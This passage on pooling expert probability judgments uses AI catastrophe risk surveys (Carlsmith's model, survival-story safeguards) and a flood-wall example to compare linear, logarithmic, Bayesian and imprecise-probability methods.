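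But Smith either wired the house or didn't, whereas each of Froolow's totals combines different people's opinions, so the share of combinations below 3% isn't the probability that the world has a hidden feature that makes AI safe. The survey couldn't measure that probability, because it asked for only one number per step. Someone who is sure that a step is a fair coin toss answers 50%, and so does someone who thinks the step is equally likely to be almost certain or almost impossible, though only the second person expects research to reveal which is true.

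A reader pointed out that any risk can be split in many ways. A 10% risk could be an even chance of a 1% risk or a 19% risk, or it could be a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. A funder can't use such a split until somebody says what separates the cases, and whether it is a fact to discover or something people can still change.

The separate answers are more useful for finding where people disagree. Fourteen of the 42 respondents described themselves as experts, at least marginally. Their answers were close to the whole group's on most steps, but they gave a 76% chance that an AI with the power to do great damage would go on to disempower humanity, compared with the whole group's 57%. Using the experts' answer for that step alone would raise the whole group's 18.7% to 24.9%, more than halfway to the experts' 29.6%. A debate between the two groups should therefore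 start with whether people could contain such an AI.

### When the order of events matters

All these calculations keep Carlsmith's structure and change only the numbers. Froolow found eleven sets of estimates for the essay, but ten came from reviewers who put their own numbers into Carlsmith's model.

In 2023 Froolow changed the structure by adding time. In Carlsmith's model, a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, regardless of other events. In the new model, an AI catastrophe can happen only before someone discovers a way to align AI so well that the risk falls to zero. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and expected alignment in 2060, just too late to prevent it. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment first. Letting the dates vary cut the risk from 9.8% to 6.7%. Some of the reduction came from other disasters, such as nuclear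 war, that might happen before an AI catastrophe could.

The new model drew its dates at random from the survey, so it could also mix different people's dates. Suppose one person expects catastrophe in 2040 and alignment in 2060, while another expects them in 2080 and 2100. Both think catastrophe comes first. If the analyst draws the two dates separately, a quarter of the draws pair the second person's catastrophe with the first person's alignment. In those draws, alignment comes 20 years before catastrophe, so humanity is safe. Froolow's result shows that timing can matter, but some of the reduction may come from combinations like this.

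### Which outcome is the default?

In 2022, Nate Soares, a researcher who is very pessimistic about AI, criticized a more basic assumption in Carlsmith's model, that humanity is safe unless six things go wrong. Soares thinks catastrophe is the default and that many things must go right to prevent it.

The answer can reverse depending on whether the model lists things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen or things that must all go right to prevent one. With six things that each have a 50% chance, the risk is 1.6% in the first model and 98.4% in the second. People who are unsure often answer something near 50%, so a survey built on either model would largely reproduce the assumption behind it. One of Froolow's readers made this point and added that a survey built on the second model would be just as misleading as one built on the first.

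Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but their arithmetic is closer to Carlsmith's. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive for the next few thousand years:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us.
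- We can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

Any one of the four safeguards is enough to prevent destruction, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. Destruction here includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's control over their own lives. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

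In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh says that this approach reverses the usual reasoning, because it starts from destruction and asks what could save us. This changes who has to give an explanation. Cappelen and colleagues note that someone who gives the first two safeguards together an 80% chance must still give the last two together at least 75% to keep the risk at or below 5%. But the approach doesn't reverse the multiplication as Soares does, because destruction still requires several failures in a row, and middling answers still give a low total.

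Small differences at each step can also compound into very large ones. A strong optimist who gives each safeguard a 90% chance of working puts the risk of destruction at 0.01%, while a pessimist who gives each one 10% puts it at 66%. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the optimist's, but the paper mistakenly describes this as the ratio of their chances of survival. Those differ only by a factor of about three.

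The average of the optimist's and pessimist's totals is 33%. If the analyst averages their answers for each safeguard first, every safeguard gets 50% and the total is 6.25%, the same as for one person who is unsure about all four.

### Safeguards that fail together, and ones nobody has listed

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even someone with no idea how well the safeguards work shouldn't give each a 50% chance of working. We will probably use AI to monitor AI, and that works only if the monitoring AI shares our goals. Suppose half the chance of successful monitoring depends on alignment. If alignment has already failed, that chance drops from 50% to 25%, and the overall risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If monitoring could also depend on a research ban that has already failed, the risk is 10.4%.

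Trying one safeguard can weaken another. In Grossi's example, an accident leads governments to restrict AI research, and funding runs out. Powerful AI arrives anyway, largely by improving itself, and people understand it less well than they would have if research had continued. An expert's probability for monitoring should then depend on whether anyone tried a ban, as well as on whether the ban failed.

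Ways of surviving that aren't on the list lower the estimated chance of catastrophe. Adding one unknown safeguard with a 50% chance of working halves the 6.25%, and adding four brings it to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that no particular number has a sensible basis, because nobody knows how many unknown safeguards there are. Analysts of earthquakes and oil prices had the same problem with models missing from their lists. The fall to 0.39% is probably too steep, though, because it assumes that each safeguard works or fails independently of the others. If four plausible safeguards have already failed, a fifth is less likely to work.

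The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested using incomplete lists to bound the risk. A model that leaves out some ways to survive gives an upper bound, and one that leaves out some ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their model gives an upper bound. They also accept Dung's proposed fifth way to survive, in which many powerful AI systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest. But they doubt that their original list overstates the risk by much. If you have thought of all the usual reasons a friend might miss your party, they say, you would be surprised if the real reason were something else.

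The two bounds make a range only if the same person fills in both models, for the same outcome and the same period. Carlsmith's 5% and the 6.25% from four coin tosses don't make a range, because the first is one person's estimate for 2070 and the second is an illustration covering thousands of years. To get a range from a panel, an analyst would have to ask every member both sets of questions and work out each member's two totals before pooling them.

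## Can a pooled estimate be right although nobody holds it?

Even pooling each expert's whole forecast can produce a probability that no one on the panel holds. The flood town's linear pool gives a 50% chance that water will overtop a 5 m wall. Every expert in both camps rejects that figure, but it can still be the right probability for the council to use.

### Betting between two camps

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the town's highest flood exceeds 7 m. Camp A thinks the ticket is worthless, and camp B values it at about $98. Someone who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right should value it at about $49, because the chance of such a flood is then

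$$\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times 0.977\approx 0.49$$

Camp B would call $49 a bargain and camp A would call it absurd, but neither opinion is a reason for this person to change the price. Pricing tickets by the logarithmic pool would be a costly mistake. It assigns a probability of only about 3 in 100,000 to values above 7 m, so the tickets would sell for less than a cent each.

The pool is therefore the bettor's distribution, which answers O'Hagan's question about whose it is. The bettor doesn't know which camp to believe, and has a reason to bet by the pool as long as its weights are the bettor's own probabilities that each camp is right. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a different defense by Dennis Lindley and by Genest and Zidek, who argued that a pool is no individual's belief and so needn't behave like one. That argument excuses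 a pool's inconsistencies but doesn't give anyone a reason to bet by it.

### The average beats the average expert

Another defense doesn't depend on what the weights mean. Let $y$ be the true value, $f_i$ the experts' forecasts and $\bar f$ their weighted average. Then

$$\sum_i w_i(f_i-y)^2=\sum_i w_i\big[(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)\big]^2$$

$$=(\bar f-y)^2+\sum_i w_i(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The cross term disappears because the weighted gaps between the forecasts and their average sum to zero. The last sum can't be negative, so the squared error of the average never exceeds the experts' average squared error.

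If the highest flood turns out to be 8 m, camp A's forecast of 2 m has a squared error of 36 and camp B's forecast of 8 m has a squared error of 0, for an average of 18. The pooled forecast of 5 m has a squared error of 9. The difference of 9 is the variance of the two forecasts around their average.

The proof doesn't require the experts to be skilled, independent or well calibrated. But it compares the pool with the average expert, not the best one, and here camp B was exactly right. The proof also depends on using squared error. If the town won a prize for forecasting within 1 m of the flood, picking a camp at random would win almost half the time, while a forecast of 5 m would almost never win.

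The linear pool's full curve has a better guarantee. With equal weights, its height at the true value is at least half that of the better camp's curve. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast by minus the logarithm of that height, so the pool scores at most log 2, or about 0.7, worse than the better camp, whichever camp that is. Someone who can't tell which camp is right therefore loses very little by keeping both peaks, whereas camp A's curve alone scores 72 worse than camp B's if the flood reaches 8 m.

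### Treating the reports as evidence

A decision maker can also treat each expert's report as evidence, much like a reading from an instrument. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa called this approach supra-Bayesian in 1976, although it goes back to Winkler's 1968 paper and to work by Peter Morris. The decision maker starts with a probability of their own and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{false})}$$

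A pooled estimate can be more extreme than any expert's figure. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) discusses David Christensen's example of a doctor who is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug. An equally qualified colleague works it out independently and is 96% sure of the same dose. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although the colleague has confirmed the answer.

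Easwaran and colleagues instead multiply the odds, a rule that George Boole published in 1857. The doctors' odds are about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, so the combined odds are about 776 to 1, or 99.9%. This agrees with Bayes' rule if the first doctor expects the colleague to report high figures more often when the dose is right, in certain proportions. Suppose the colleague answers in multiples of 10%, and would say 90% with probability 9/55 if the dose is right and 1/55 if it is wrong. Hearing "90%" then multiplies the first doctor's odds by nine.

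Multiplying odds also gives the same result whatever order people meet in, unlike repeated averaging. Someone at 30% who averages first with a person at 50% and then with one at 80% ends up at 60%, but meeting them in the opposite order gives 52.5%. Multiplying the odds gives 63% either way. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, arrive at the same rule from the requirement that it shouldn't matter which of two newspaper columns a person reads first. Under this rule, a reader at 40% who learns that a columnist is at 80% should move to 73%, rather than to the average of 60%.

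The rule assumes that the experts' evidence is independent once we know whether the claim is true. When they share background knowledge, the decision maker has to correct for counting it more than once. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends in Southern California who all know that 80% of days there are sunny. If all three report 80% for Saturday, they have learned nothing new, and the answer is 80%. Suppose instead that each has checked a separate forecast and reports 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 729 to 1, but this counts the shared 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, three times. Dividing by 4 twice leaves about 46 to 1, or 98%.

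Ignoring shared sources can make a pooled estimate far too confident. If ten jurors who are each right 80% of the time independently reach the same verdict, the odds that they are right are about a million to one. The same calculation gives the same odds for a vote of 1,010 to 1,000, because only the difference of ten counts. That much confidence is unjustified when experts split 1,010 to 1,000 between two camps, because the members of a camp aren't independent.

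### Can a linear pool match the Bayesian answer?

Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, define an expert as someone who started with your beliefs and has since learned more, so you would adopt her probability if you heard only hers. When you hear from two such experts, you can combine their probabilities and your shared starting probability in a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one. They proved that this sum can't agree with Bayes' rule if all three weights are positive.

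A pooled estimate can be right although nobody holds it, as a version of an example credited to Mark Schervish shows. You and two experts start by thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, so you all give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. Each expert then watches a separate set of eight tosses, sees seven heads, and moves to 80%. Anyone who had seen all 16 tosses would say 83%. The linear formula gives that figure only with weights of 10/18 on each expert's estimate and −2/18 on the original 50%. The negative weight corrects for the shared starting point, which is included in both experts' estimates and would otherwise be counted twice.

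An ordinary linear pool gives no weight to the starting probability. If it gives both experts positive weight, it agrees with Bayes' rule only if they always report the same figure. Suppose an equal-weight average were correct. After hearing the first expert say 70%, you would adopt 70%, so you must expect your final figure to be 70% on average. Since that figure is halfway between the two reports, you must also expect the second expert to say 70% on average. The same holds if you hear the second expert first, and each report can match the other on average in this way only if the two are always equal. *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools* (Dawid and Mortera, 2020) corrected an error in later work on this question, but the impossibility result still holds.

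The logarithmic pool does better here. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2020) consider people who start with the same distribution, each learn something true, and then reveal their full updated distributions. They prove that the logarithmic pool always gives the Bayesian answer in this setting and that no other rule does. Neyman's monster example is close to this setting, because each expert looked under a bed and nearly ruled it out.

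These theorems cover people who would agree if they exchanged all their information, which doesn't describe rival camps. Dawid and colleagues note that there is a limit to how much such experts can disagree. Before you hear them, you must expect each expert's report to equal the shared starting probability on average, so one can't always be below 50% while the other is always above it, as the two camps are on whether the flood will top 5 m. Baccelli and Stewart quote the game theorist Robert Aumann's remark that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as an implicit exchange of information, but not if the differences are innate.

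If you already know which camp an expert belongs to, her report may tell you almost nothing. Easwaran and colleagues discuss a basketball fan who tends to be too optimistic about his team. If you would expect him to say 60% whether the team is going to win or lose, hearing him say it gives you no reason to change your mind. A member of camp A will say "2 m" whether or not there is a lake, so a tenth such report shouldn't make you more confident that there is no lake.

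Romeijn reaches a similar view of weights. He shows that averaging with one peer can agree with Bayes' rule. He also shows that, under certain assumptions, the peer's weight is the chance that the peer endorses a claim when it is true minus the chance that the peer endorses it when it is false. A peer who endorses 75% of true claims and 25% of false ones gets a weight of 0.5. Someone whose answer about the lake doesn't depend on the facts gets a weight of zero. The council has to base its weights on something else, such as maps or a survey.

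### Weights have to move

If the weights are probabilities that each model is right, Bayes' rule determines how they change after new evidence $E$:

$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\,p_i(E)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(E)}$$

In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, one person gives each of two coins a 1/3 chance of heads and another gives each a 2/3 chance. Suppose you are sure that one of them is right about both coins, and you trust them equally. If the first coin lands heads, the second person is more likely to be right, so the chance that the other coin lands heads should rise from 1/2 to 5/9. If you keep the weights fixed, it stays at 1/2. After seven heads in ten tosses of one coin, the second person's weight should be 94% and the chance of another head 65%, but fixed weights still give 50%.

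Suppose a plane surveys the mountains in the flood town example and finds no lake. Both camps agree that the survey would miss a lake one time in five and never report one that wasn't there. Camp B's weight should fall from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. An analyst who pools the camps' updated curves with the old weights will miss this change, as with the geologist's flood debris.

### How high should the wall be?

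Suppose the wall costs $1 million per meter and a flood that overtops it does $20 million of damage. The expected cost of a wall of height $h$, in millions of dollars, is

$$h+20\,P(\text{flood}>h)$$

Raising the wall slightly is worthwhile as long as the probability density at its top is above 1/20 per meter. The linear pool's density drops below that level twice, just above each peak, at about 3.0 m and 9.0 m. The expected costs at those heights are $13.2 million and $9.2 million, so the best height under the linear pool is 9.0 m. The logarithmic pool has one peak, and the best height under it is 6.2 m.

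| Wall | Who or what recommends it | Cost if camp A is right | Cost if camp B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 m | Camp A | $3.4 million | $23.2 million | $13.3 million |
| 5.0 m | The mean of the linear pool | $5.0 million | $25.0 million | $15.0 million |
| 6.2 m | The logarithmic pool | $6.2 million | $26.2 million | $16.2 million |
| 9.0 m | The linear pool | $9.0 million | $9.4 million | $9.2 million |
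| 9.2 m | Camp B | $9.2 million | $9.4 million | $9.3 million |

The two compromise walls are the worst in the table because they cost more than camp A's wall but would be just as useless against camp B's flood. The logarithmic pool also hides this problem, because its curve gives the 6.2 m wall an expected cost of only $6.4 million. The linear pool leads to a good decision if the council uses the whole curve, but a bad one if it uses only the mean.

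The weights don't need to be exact, because the high wall is the better choice whenever camp B's weight is above about 29%. After the survey, that weight falls to 17%, and the best wall is only 3.1 m high. An analyst who kept the weights equal would recommend 9.0 m, which would cost the town about $2.4 million more on average.

Even the full curve of the linear pool doesn't show whether an inspection could resolve the uncertainty, which the council needs to know. If an inspection could show for certain which camp is right, the council would build either 3.2 m or 9.2 m, for an expected cost of $6.4 million. The inspection is therefore worth up to $2.9 million, ignoring the risk of a flood while the town waits. If instead there were no camps, and everyone agreed there was an even chance that some future, unpredictable landslide would create a lake, the curve would be the same but no inspection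 could help.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

A panel can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about why it is a good idea. Suppose two valleys are considering a shared grain store, which helps only if exactly one of them has a bad harvest. One expert gives the northern valley a 90% chance of a bad harvest and the southern valley 10%. The other gives the reverse. Both treat the harvests as independent, so each puts the chance that sharing helps at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

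The linear pool is also 82%, which is right if one expert is right about both valleys. But if being right about the north is no evidence of being right about the south, the correct figure is 50%, for the same reason that the aid agency's 16% could fall to 12%. Multiplying the experts' odds would be worse, because it would treat their agreement as confirmation and raise the chance to 95%. A council told only that both experts say 82% cannot see any of this.

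The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity. The best-known example is a duel, which Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler described in 2004. Suppose two men are each 90% sure of winning, and each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. Fighting is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to each of them, so both want the duel. If their beliefs are averaged, each man has a 50% chance of winning, and fighting is worth 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 to each. They can't both be right, and a friend who wanted the best for both would have good reason to stop them.

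Gilboa and his coauthors concluded that a group should be required to follow its members' unanimous preference only when they agree on the relevant probabilities. They proved that, under some technical conditions, this weaker requirement implies that the group should average its members' probabilities linearly, and their values too. This is a serious argument for the linear pool, but it doesn't determine the weights.

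### Keeping the whole set

The philosopher Isaac Levi preferred not to pool in such cases. He thought that people who disagree should suspend judgment among their distributions until inquiry settles the matter. The group's opinion is then a set of distributions, an approach known as imprecise probability. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, one person gives a claim 20% and another gives it 40%, so their collective opinion is "between 20% and 40%". The town's experts would have an interval from almost 0% to almost 100% for the probability that a flood will overtop a 5 m wall.

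That interval shows the conflict that a pooled 50% hides. A set can also avoid some inconsistencies of pooling. Rush Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana showed in 2018 that one such rule, which keeps every weighted average of the experts' distributions, meets several requirements that no standard pooling formula can meet together. For example, the analyst gets the same result whether they update on new evidence, or merge detailed outcomes, before or after forming the set.

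Lee Elkin and Gregory Wheeler also argued for sets of probabilities in 2018, partly because they thought peers who disagree should settle on an answer within the range of their views. This is sensible when two people read the same evidence differently, but it would be a mistake for Christensen's two doctors, whose separate calculations justify more confidence than either had alone.

The main drawback of a set is that it may carry very little information. Troffaes (2006), in *Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions*, points out that keeping every expert's view makes the result at least as vague as the vaguest expert's opinion, and that adding experts can never make it more precise. The opposite rule combines all the experts' constraints, so it becomes more informative with each expert, but it gives no answer when they contradict one another. Using the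 second rule when the experts agree enough to allow it, and the first otherwise, is unstable, because a small change in one expert's opinion can turn a narrow answer into a very wide one.

For the flood wall, the set is useful even though the interval runs from 0% to 100%. Whatever weight the council gives each camp, the best wall is either between 3.1 and 3.2 m or between 8.9 and 9.2 m. The council can therefore reject a 5 m or 6.2 m wall without deciding whom to believe. To choose between a low wall and a high one, it still has to judge whether camp B's chance of being right is above or below about 29%.
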